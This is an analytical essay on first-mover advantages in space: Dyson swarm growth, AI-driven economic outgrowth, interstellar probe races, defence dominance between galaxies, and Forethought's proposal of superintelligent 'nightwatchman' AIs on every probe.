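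Stone would build the swarm from asteroids instead of Mercury and estimates, using an unpublished version of the Mercury model, that this would take 20 to 60 years. In Stone's example, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years of feedback and about 150 times after five. If the first mover began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

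A large government could afford that, since it is less than two years of NASA's budget. But if the government waited another four years and the swarm grew another 80-fold in that time, catching up would cost more than $3 trillion, and perhaps no country could build and launch that many collectors at any price.

Even an unfinished swarm would make its owner far more powerful than anyone on Earth. According to Stone, 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but that figure matches neither the sunlight reaching Earth nor the energy people use. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts, which is about 2 million times the sunlight reaching Earth. It is about 2 × 10^10 times the energy people use, or 3 × 10^10 on Ord's lower estimate of that use. The 700 million may describe a complete swarm, which would supply roughly that many times the sunlight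 reaching Earth if it were one-third efficient.

The correction doesn't weaken Stone's argument, because a thousandth of the swarm is only ten doublings short of the whole. In the Mercury model, the owner would reach that thousandth about seven years before completing the swarm.

### Outgrowing everyone on Earth

The contest might be decided before anyone builds in space. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow to make up almost the whole world economy without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, countries can use their output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth might then keep accelerating, and the larger economy would pull further ahead, whereas economies that all grew at the same steady rate would keep the same relative sizes.

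Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the countries with the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would grow faster than it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others combined. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

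Davidson is more convinced by the objection that copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Suppose American AI systems advise German factories on how to make robots. Those robots, and the robots they build, will be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected secrets to become easier to keep, because once AI systems did all the research there would be no human scientists to leak it. They thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a lead of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

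Davidson also considers a single company with $1 trillion of machinery that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else has now. Davidson at first expected machinery to double only about once a year after AI matched human abilities, but now considers much faster doubling more plausible.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent even if no country takes more than a proportional share of it. A country with 60% of world output might take 60% of the solar system, which would not change its share. But a lead in technology normally fades, because others catch up when there is little left to discover. A country that took 90% of the solar system while it briefly had 90% of world output would keep that 90% after others had caught up. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly all of the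 solar system.

### Rivals, secrecy and shade

One commenter on Stone's model doubted that a long gap would ever open, because a country that could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and so could its competitors. None of them would wait a year, since at those speeds it would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Stone replied that a weaker country might put everything into space while the leader was busy on Earth. That is possible, but the leader would have to ignore the project for some time. A delay of a few months is easier to imagine, and it would leave room for several powers with eight-month doublings but not with one-month doublings.

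Stone is only about 20% sure that a first mover could hide what it was doing, and even then not for long. Stone suggests that a company might pass the work off as asteroid mining, turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth, or build on the far side of the Sun. Another commenter thought the work would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

Noticing the swarm helps other countries only if they do so early. In the Mercury model, the collectors would match humanity's present power supply after about ten years. After about twenty, they would cover as much area as Earth's disc and give off a great deal of heat, but by then their owner would have more than ten thousand times as much power as everyone on Earth. Other countries would have to object, or start building, in the first decade. If the swarm doubled every month, those countries would have about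 a year.

The owner of a swarm could also lose its sunlight. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out, and surrounding the Sun at half the distance takes only a quarter of the area. Stone expects a race inwards until the collectors would be too hot to work, and therefore doubts that several owners could coexist. The same race is a reason to doubt that the first owner would be the last. A dark plate at Mercury's distance settles at about 260°C, and at half that distance it would reach about 480°C. A latecomer whose collectors still worked at 480°C could take the light from a complete swarm farther out, unless the swarm's owner used its power to stop them.

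Stone also thinks that a much more intelligent actor might defeat one with much more power. The owner of a swarm run by AI of roughly human ability would have good reason to fear a superintelligent AI on Earth.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Several companies plan to put data centres in orbit around Earth, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. SpaceX has gone furthest, applying in January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company described this as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply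 to objectors, gives the more ordinary purpose of meeting growing demand for AI computing.

On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan to launch a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX had wanted an exemption from the usual deadlines, but it must launch one satellite by November 2033 and half of them by November 2038 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). It has until November 2040 to launch the full million, although Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* notes that the authorisation doesn't specify whether it has to launch them all.

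The hardware is at an early stage. On 1 December, Nvidia announced the computing platform for SpaceX's Starmind satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) describes a design with up to 150 kilowatts of solar power and says Elon Musk expects the first prototypes in 2027 at the earliest. SpaceX's giant rocket, Starship, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released satellites (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning ship (Kennedy, 2026, *Is Starmind Realistic?*).

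A million such satellites would have a peak output of 150 billion watts, about 1% of the energy people use. Reaching a thousandth of the Sun's output would take another 41 doublings. Still, 150 billion watts is about 50 times what the first square kilometre of panels supplies in the Mercury model, so power wouldn't be the limit. The satellites come from factories on Earth, and to launch twice as many, SpaceX needs roughly twice the factories and rockets. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told Scientific American that even a very small failure rate would leave many dead satellites in the way. A 1% rate would leave 10,000, almost as many satellites as SpaceX has in orbit today.

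Space industry that can build more of itself is still only a plan. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* recalls Musk saying that SpaceX will build "a self-growing city on the Moon". But Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that its orbital data centres and its settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technology. American law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX privately expects. NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built one. Startups have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, but the two most recent missions to collect asteroid material brought back about 5 grams and 120 grams.

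SpaceX has a long lead in launching things into space. It launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, and its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, shows that a single shareholder, Musk, can choose most of the board. Cheap launches would matter most at the beginning, when the first machines still have to come from Earth. Stone guesses that construction of a Dyson swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on how soon AI can do most human work.

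## Whether the first probes to leave shut out later ones

Whoever owned a Dyson swarm would need less than a day to launch a probe toward every reachable galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg designed their swarm for this purpose, and the "six hours" in their paper's title is how long the Sun would take to supply the energy. But if launching is that easy, rivals can do it too, perhaps later and with better craft, and an early launch secures little if later probes can overtake it.

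### A probe for every galaxy

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the part of the probe that lands and copies itself would weigh about 30 grams. They chose this mass partly because an acorn can weigh as little as one gram. Launchers near the Sun, such as long electromagnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, and most probes would carry rockets to brake because nothing at the destination would stop them. The table's figures are for launchers that waste half of the swarm's power, and speeds are given as fractions of the speed of light, c.

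| How the probe brakes | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies in range | Mass of all probes | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 8 billion tonnes | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 23 billion tonnes | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 830 million tonnes | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 million tonnes | 24 minutes |

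Even the heaviest fleet would have less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass. In the last row, the expansion of the universe slows the probes down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. On arrival, each probe would build a swarm of its own and launch probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

The plan is sensitive to the size of the payload. If the part that copies itself weighed 500 tonnes, like one designed in 1980, collecting the energy would take between about 750 and 11,400 years. The plan is even more sensitive to dust. At 0.99c, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must leave for each of the farthest galaxies for one to arrive, and round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous grains would raise it to about 700 trillion.

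The apparent absence of aliens is another reason for caution. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, modelled self-spreading machines that cross between galaxies. If they travelled at close to the speed of light, roughly one launch per billion galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Perhaps nobody has launched any, or such journeys are much harder than they seem in theory.

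### How resources buy speed

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) asked what would happen if two groups with fully developed technology raced for the same destinations. He assumed that both could convert matter completely into energy, and that nobody could take a place from whoever settled it first.

Suppose a group has matter of mass R. It makes a share f into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc². Accelerating the probes, whose total mass is fR, takes (γ − 1)fRc². Here γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which equals 1 for a probe at rest and grows without limit as its speed v approaches c. If the group spends all its energy on the launch, the two amounts are equal:

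(γ − 1)f = 1 − f, so γ = 1/f.

Putting this into the definition of γ gives

v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that makes half its matter into probes can launch them at 0.87c, and one that uses a tenth can launch them at 0.995c. The speed depends only on this share, so a richer group isn't automatically faster. But it can build the same fleet from a smaller share of its matter, which leaves more energy for each probe.

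Suppose A has two units of matter and B has one. Each sends probes weighing half a unit in total to the same hundred stars, all 100 light years away. The probes make up half of B's matter but only a quarter of A's, so B's fly at 0.87c and A's at 0.97c. A's probes arrive after 103 years and B's after 115, so A gets every star.

B could do better by spending everything it has on ten of the stars. Its share would fall to a twentieth, and its probes would arrive after 100.1 years, about three years before A's. But if A knew the plan, it could spend slightly more than B on the same ten stars and still have almost a whole unit left for the other ninety. So B gains only if A doesn't know which stars B has chosen. Sandberg concludes that the group with the most resources wins unless it is surprised, and that the weaker side should keep its plans secret and choose targets at random.

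The weaker side also has reason to gamble. If probes have a top speed and both sides have reached it, extra energy no longer helps, and each side can only hope that its own probe survives and the other's doesn't. Sandberg expects this to tempt groups into launching early or launching probes that will probably fail. The richer group can settle the safe targets and leave its rival with the dangerous ones.

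A group without rivals that wants to finish settling the universe as early as possible should send slow probes to near galaxies and fast ones to far galaxies, so that they all arrive at the same time. This saves energy where speed isn't needed. In a race it would be a mistake, because a rival's faster probes could reach the near galaxies first.

### When a later launch arrives first

Suppose one probe leaves now at speed v1 for a place at distance L, and another leaves after a delay d at a higher speed v2. The first takes L/v1 and the second takes d + L/v2, counting from the first launch. The second therefore arrives first if

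L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > d.

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 8.4 years to reach it. Even light takes 4.2 years, so a probe launched more than 4.2 years after the first could not arrive before it, however advanced the later probe was.

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at 0.99c would take about 2,525,000 years to get there. A rival that leaves 1,000 years later can overtake it by flying at about 0.9904c, which requires only 2.3% more energy per kilogram.

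The longest delay that anyone could make up is the difference between the first probe's travel time and light's.

| Destination | First probe at 0.5c | First probe at 0.99c | First probe at 0.999c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 15 days | 37 hours |
| A star 100,000 light years away | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |

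Someone who wanted only the nearest stars would have good reason to hurry, but someone who wanted other galaxies could usually spend centuries improving their probes, or deciding what to use the galaxies for, without losing much. Sandberg notes that on a trip of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by one part in a billion. He infers that rival groups might all wait until their technology had stopped improving. The richest group would then win, so a poorer one might prefer to leave quietly before the others.

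A similar calculation applies to a single civilisation that just wants to arrive soon. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the space probe Voyager 1 in 2015. If that growth continued, a crew facing a 100-year trip should wait 33 years for a faster ship, and would arrive about 55 years from now. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the trip takes less than about 22 years, which is the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

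Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and there is reason to doubt it, since no craft launched after Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster. But if AI sped up engineering progress tenfold, the threshold would drop to about two years. Light takes longer than that to reach any other star, so probes launched later would arrive sooner until ships were close to the speed of light and could get little faster.

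### Where speeds stop rising

A later probe can overtake an earlier one only if it can fly faster. If no probe could survive above 0.9903c, the longest delay that a latecomer to Andromeda could make up behind a 0.99c rival would fall from 25,000 years to about 765, so it could not make up the 1,000-year lead. If the first probe were already flying at the maximum speed, no later probe could overtake it at any distance. One participant in an online discussion of probes guessed that engineers would reach that speed before anyone had worked out what to do with the cosmos, in which case the race would start while people were still reflecting.

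Dust is one thing that could limit a probe's speed. Sandberg assumes that a probe can't survive a collision that releases enough energy to break all its chemical bonds, which for diamond is about 66 megajoules per kilogram. A grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram would then limit a one-kilogram probe to about 0.63c. A ten-kilogram probe could reach 0.97c, and a hundred-kilogram probe 0.9995c. A group with more energy can launch heavier probes, so dust wouldn't limit every group to the same speed. How often a probe would meet such large grains is uncertain. Most interstellar dust is far smaller, but Sandberg cites recent evidence that there may be more large grains than astronomers expected.

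Real materials may fail sooner. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) estimates that at only 0.2c, dust could wear away about half a millimetre of a craft's surface on the way to Alpha Centauri. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), there was no theory of how dust grains strike solid targets at such speeds, and a craft might need a thick, heavy shield in front. Sending more probes would make up for some losses. Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* describes a proposed mission in which about 30% of the probes would still be in the swarm on arrival, though not all the losses would come from collisions.

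Thin gas is dangerous too, because it hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons. At 0.94c, the beam would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre. Sandberg calculates that at 0.9966c, a cube one metre across would reach 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach 0.99995c before it got that hot. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) point out in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* that light left over from the Big Bang also slows fast craft. This drag matters only at far higher speeds.

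For many probes, the need to brake may be the main limit on speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram payload from 0.8c with a fusion rocket takes a probe of about 14 tonnes, while stopping it from 0.99c would take more than a billion tonnes. With an antimatter rocket, a probe of about three kilograms could stop the same payload from 0.99c, so a group that launches later with better engines might still arrive well ahead.

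### Taking the neighbourhood first

A poorer group can also overtake a richer one by collecting resources on the way. In Sandberg's example, the destination is 200 light years away. Group 1 has 80% of the solar system's resources and sends its probes straight there at 0.83c, which takes 240 years. Group 2 has the other 20%. If its probes also went straight there, they would travel at only 0.55c and take 361 years.

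Group 2 instead spreads outwards at 0.55c, takes over the nearby stars, and then uses all the resources it has gathered to race to the destination. In the best case it arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of Group 1. This works because the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. Sandberg assumes 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year. At that density, Group 2 gains almost one solar system's worth after seven years, which is just enough to win, and nearly five after twelve. But if it gathers for more than 40 years it must lose, because even light would need another 200 years to reach the destination.

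The example leaves out the time needed to turn newly reached matter into launch energy. In their earlier work, Armstrong and Sandberg put this at roughly 40 years, which would take up the whole period in which Group 2 can win, though it would hardly matter in a race over two million light years. Sandberg also calls Group 1's plan a major strategic mistake, since it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars and then used those stars for its own dash. Gathering resources first therefore helps a poorer group only if its rival makes such a mistake, and otherwise favours whoever is already ahead in nearby space.

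Jordan Stone draws a similar lesson in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, imagining one actor who leaves for Alpha Centauri at once and another who stays to build a Dyson swarm. Without a swarm for power, the traveller might depend on lasers in the solar system to speed the craft up and later slow it down. The swarm's owner could block the beam when the craft needed to slow down, and it would fly past its target.

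Stone is unsure whether, once several actors have swarms, any of them could reach most other stars before the rest, partly because the amount of dust varies so much between routes. Stone finds it hard to imagine the first to arrive having more than a few years' lead. Even a lead that short might be decisive if the first arrivals could fortify a star system before the others reached it.

### Settling out of everyone's reach

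Some settlers might leave early to get away from other people. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) considered what would happen if powerful groups tried to control weaker ones in deep space. They expected competing groups either to flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or to expand in large numbers and claim as much as they could. Both would be fairly easy for any reasonably large group that could expand its industry using whatever material it found.

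The expansion of the universe could make an escape permanent, because settlers who left early could reach galaxies that would be out of range for anyone who left Earth later.

The lead settlers need to shut out pursuers depends on how fast the two sides travel. If both travel at nearly the speed of light, even a one-year lead puts a few galaxies out of the pursuers' reach. Slower settlers would need a far longer lead. A craft that maintains 99% of the speed of light by refuelling on the way can get about 99% as far as light. The distance that light can still cover shrinks by only about one part in 15 billion a year, so pursuers at nearly light speed could leave more than 100 million years after such a craft and still reach any galaxy it could.

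Settlers might be safer if nobody knew where they had gone. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that by the time a dominant group learned which way the settlers went, it might be too late to catch them, especially if they already lived around several stars. Many small groups could also leave in different directions, too many for anyone to chase.

The surest way to stop others from settling the universe is to get everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg think a dominant group might send "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for it. The probes could wait there unobtrusively and stop anyone else from settling. This complicates the long reflection, because a government that wanted to keep distant galaxies untouched might decide that it had to occupy them all before the reflection was finished. Occupying them with probes would leave their resources unused, but it would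 also give whoever controlled the probes a veto over every later plan.

### Probes that copy themselves in flight

An online critic of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan argued that even a probe in every galaxy wouldn't secure those galaxies. The plan's probes do nothing on the way and must land and build before they can spread to other stars. The critic proposed probes that gather material and copy themselves while still moving, so that they reach all parts of a galaxy at about the same time.

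Suppose ordinary probes leave at 0.99c, and 10,000 years later someone launches the copying kind at the same speed. When the later probes arrive, the first ones have had 10,000 years to spread from wherever they landed, so they can hold at most the stars within 10,000 light years. That is at most about 4% of the area of a disc-shaped galaxy 100,000 light years across, and the later probes could take the rest.

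Such a probe would be hard to build. One commenter objected that a craft can use material it passes only if it brings the material up to its own speed or slows down to collect it. If a probe at 0.99c swept up stationary matter equal to its own mass, it would slow to about 0.87c and have to burn much of that matter to recover. The critic replied that a probe might stop rarely enough to average more than 0.9c. Occasional stops can even help probes that would otherwise coast, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could get 86% farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again.

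A simpler answer is for the first mover to aim a probe at every star from the beginning. On Sandberg's figures, a solar system's worth of matter, perfectly converted, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each star in the reachable universe, but this would use up the Sun as well as the planets. With only the power of a Dyson swarm, the first mover might have to settle galaxies in two steps and accept the risk the critic describes.

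### What a race would waste

The same critic expected competing probes to burn a large proportion of everything within reach as fuel. Sandberg disagrees, because extra energy stops adding useful speed long before the universe's supply runs out. One solar system can supply enough energy to launch the probes at 0.87c. Launching them at a γ of 100 million, about where light from the Big Bang becomes a serious obstacle, takes about 100 million times as much. The fuel would therefore come from at most about 100 million solar systems, a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. The radius of the region that the settlers would have to harvest would grow by a factor of only 464.

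Sandberg allows two exceptions. Settlers might need enormous numbers of probes for one to get through a dangerous region, or they might have reached the top speed and be launching more and more probes in the hope that one would arrive first. The second is close to Wei Dai's worry that settlers would spend spare energy on more ships instead of faster ones. Sandberg's result makes it unlikely that speed alone would consume much, but it doesn't limit how much rivals might consume once they are equally fast.

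Settlers could waste far more after they arrive. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation could do about 10^30 times as much computing with the same resources if it waited until the universe was much colder. Even if that figure is far too high, using resources early would yield much less, and settlers who feared losing theirs would have a reason to do so anyway.

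Sandberg therefore warns against letting settlement happen "in any form". People who lose contact with one another can no longer enforce an agreement, so bad ground rules, or none at all, could lead to massive losses. Carl Shulman suggests probes that obey later orders, which would allow some correction, but slowly. If people on Earth changed their minds 1,000 years after launching a probe at 0.99c, their message would take another 99,000 years to reach it.

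## Whether rules can be enforced between stars

An early launch closes off other people's choices for good only if latecomers can't capture places that are already settled. Several writers think they couldn't, because defending a place in deep space would take far fewer resources than capturing it. This condition, called defence dominance, would make settlers safe from their neighbours but also very hard to punish.

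### Burning what the invader wants

Sandberg assumed that nobody could take a place from its first settlers, partly because the settlers could threaten to destroy whatever the invader had come for. Ćirković also described this threat. Settlers who can convert matter into energy could carry it out, and the invader would have used up resources on the journey and gained nothing.

A threat by settlers to destroy everything in their star system deters an invader only if the invader believes it. Suppose conquering the system would use up resources equal to 1% of its value. An invader would gain on average by attacking unless it thought the settlers were at least 99% likely to carry out the threat, and settlers who expected to live under the new rulers might well surrender instead. If conquest would use up half of the system's value, a 50% chance would be enough to deter an attack. The threat therefore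 helps most where conquest already takes a lot of resources.

Threatening to burn one's own resources also fails to deter an invader who wants something other than resources. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and attacks a neighbour to remove the resources that the neighbour uses to cause pain. Burning those resources would achieve what the attacker wanted.

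### Lasers, projectiles and fleets

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more detailed case for defence dominance in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, in which each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. The galaxies are only 2.5 million light years apart, which favours the attacker.

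A civilization in Andromeda could begin an attack with lasers. If Dyson swarms across that galaxy aimed at one spot, they might deliver 10^35 watts, enough to blow Earth apart in about a millisecond. (Millidge gives ten microseconds, which is an arithmetic error.) Earth would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

Aiming the beam is much harder. Astronomers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be after five million years, but not where a habitat will be if it changes course at random. They would have to spread the beam over everywhere the habitat might have gone, which would weaken the beam.

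The table gives rough estimates of how much a habitat would have to change its speed, just after the attacker last observed it, for the beam to be no brighter than sunlight on Earth. The estimates ignore gravity and assume the attacker uses all its power on that one habitat.

| Attacker's distance | Power of the beam | Age of the attacker's information | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
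| 10 light minutes | The Sun's output | 20 minutes | 250,000 km per second |
| 4.2 light years (nearest star) | The Sun's output | 8.4 years | 1.1 km per second |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 10^35 watts | 5 million years | 30 metres per second |

Dodging an attack is hopeless within a solar system but easy over the distances between galaxies. Millidge therefore proposes that defenders take their stars apart for fuel and live in billions of wandering habitats. Attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defenders would be safer, but they would communicate more slowly and could no longer build very large, dense computers, which might be what they most wanted.

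*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, objects that Millidge underestimates how much a beam spreads between galaxies. By the standard formula, visible light needs an emitter about 50 million kilometres wide to hit a spot 300 kilometres in radius in another galaxy, whereas Millidge suggests a width of thousands of kilometres. The critique's figure is thousands of times too high. A Dyson swarm would be wide enough, so the weapon is harder to build than Millidge thought but not impossible.

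A projectile avoids the aiming problem because it can detect its target on the way and steer toward it. But it is slower than light, so if it left Andromeda at 0.9c, light from the launch would reach the Milky Way about 280,000 years before the projectile. Defenders who missed the launch might still notice the projectile when it hit the thicker gas and dust around the galaxy.

The defenders could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser could boil material off one side, which would blind its sensors and push it off course. Space is almost empty, so it would then probably hit nothing. The critique's objection is that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile from one light hour away would take about 10^20 joules. But launching it at 0.9c takes more than 10^26 joules, so even by that estimate, deflecting it would take less than a millionth of the energy needed to launch it. The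 attacker's best hope is to overwhelm the defenders by sending many projectiles and decoys at once.

Invasion fleets are the least promising because they have to slow down. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust toward its destination, possibly for thousands of years, so the defenders could see it coming. A magnetic sail can brake without fuel, but it also glows. The surviving invaders would be millions of years' travel from their supplies, facing defenders with all their industry nearby. Millidge thinks small self-replicating probes might get in after a long bombardment and build among the wreckage. But attackers in Andromeda would wait five million years to learn whether their first shots had hit.

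### Doubts about the defender's advantage

The balance between attack and defence depends mostly on distance. Millidge expects the two to be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage for defenders. Sandberg thinks Earth orbit is especially dangerous because objects there are close together and move fast. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that even there the balance is shifting towards defence, because countries now use constellations of thousands of satellites. Millidge's habitats also rely on being spread out, but they are much harder to find than satellites.

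The critique of Millidge's essay also calls the essay's reasoning circular because it assumes two equally powerful sides. Real opponents would often be unequal, particularly soon after settlement. A probe that lands with 30 grams of machinery can't defend a star system, let alone a galaxy. Millidge himself expects short wars when rival settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time. The first to arrive would be secure only after building defences, which might take decades around one star and far longer across a galaxy.

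Surprise attack is another danger. Millidge thinks a first strike could destroy a civilisation that still lived around its stars, where its energy is easiest to collect. To stay safe, settlers would have to accept the drawbacks of dispersal for millions of years, probably without ever seeing an attack, and some would surely stop bothering.

Millidge excludes faster-than-light travel and other new physics, which could remove the protection that distance gives defenders. Assadi draws a historical parallel with the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the main continents, but the islanders kept their way of life because nobody could easily reach them. That protection lasted until navigation improved.

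Distance offers even less protection against persuasion. A message travels at the speed of light, takes few resources to send and doesn't need to brake. Millidge sets such attacks aside by assuming a unified civilisation whose AI systems constantly correct errors. He also expects defenders to win at hacking, because cryptography has so far favoured them. But that record covers only a few decades of attacks by people, so it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Settlers could refuse to listen to strangers, but they would then miss offers of trade and warnings of danger.

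I think the case for defence dominance is strong between distant galaxies, moderate between stars and weak inside a solar system.

### Safe neighbours and permanent claims

If defenders have the advantage, people with unusual values don't have to outcompete their neighbours to survive. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who discussed Millidge's analysis in 2026, expects a fairly peaceful patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. He adds that the land grab might take only a few million years, and that what people do in the next few centuries could permanently affect its outcome.

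The same advantage protects settlers who break the rules. Suppose a group leaves during a pause in settlement and takes a thousand stars. Once it is established, removing it might take more resources than the stars are worth. If the group tortured the inhabitants, outsiders might be unable to rescue them.

Assadi uses his three conditions (a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage) to calculate a minimum chance of a future that almost nobody would have chosen. For example, someone might put the chance of no world government at 70%, the chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government at 60%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if the other two are absent at 30%. Multiplying these gives about 13%. The calculation assumes that competition will decide the future if all three conditions fail.

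Governments and coordination both work less well over long distances. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They were able to enforce this system themselves because anyone who took the wrong spot would soon meet its rightful user. But a settler in another galaxy could break an agreement millions of years before anyone found out.

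Even then, the neighbours might do nothing. Forethought points out that punishing an aggressor would take a lot of resources, and each galaxy's inhabitants would prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that people probably need to agree on some standards before they expand, since one side of an intergalactic civilisation might not hear about the other side's deals for a billion years. Even if they do agree, settlers may not follow the standards where nobody nearby can enforce them.

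### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce the rules. The AI would be called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The idea comes from a passing remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, where it was meant to protect people's shares of space.

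The nightwatchman would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in its star system. It would watch for new industry and new superintelligent AI that could threaten its control. No probe could leave the system without a copy of the nightwatchman on board, and none could break rules against wasteful racing. The nightwatchman would also stop anyone from seizing other people's property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or building something that could destroy the galaxy. To do this, it would probably need to inspect how people used their computers.

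Settlers would otherwise govern themselves. Two settlers who wanted to trade across a great distance could ask their nightwatchmen to check that both kept the bargain. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for public goods such as research or defence against aliens.

The rules could change after launch. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, they would all learn to look for it. But a vote across the Milky Way would take up to 200,000 years, since proposals would have to go out and ballots come back. Settlers in about seven-eighths of the reachable universe could receive new rules from Earth but could never send back a vote, because their galaxies are more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region.

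An enforcer that accepts updates is also open to persuasion and forgery. Someone who could imitate the legitimate authority could change the rules without defeating a single nightwatchman. Refusing all updates would remove that danger, but the nightwatchmen would then have to enforce their original rules forever.

### The authors' own objections

Forethought concedes that the proposal is itself a form of lock-in. The rules could prevent moral progress if they were too broad and too hard to change, but someone would find a way around them if they were too narrow or too easy to change. They would also make the first division of property very hard to undo, and *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to permanent ownership of galaxies. Forethought answers that its plan may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent a catastrophe, because it leaves most decisions to the settlers.

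The second objection is that a flaw shared by every nightwatchman could be disastrous, because each would control its star system. Using different designs would help, but it would also make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With ten designs, the chance that all are flawed is one in 10^20, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%. That risk might be acceptable if a failure harmed only one star system, but not if it let someone destroy everything within reach.

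Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be 100% reliable. Near-perfect reliability wouldn't be enough, because there would be so many of them. With 10^21 stars, the low end of Ord's estimate, a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure at each star would lead to about a billion failures.

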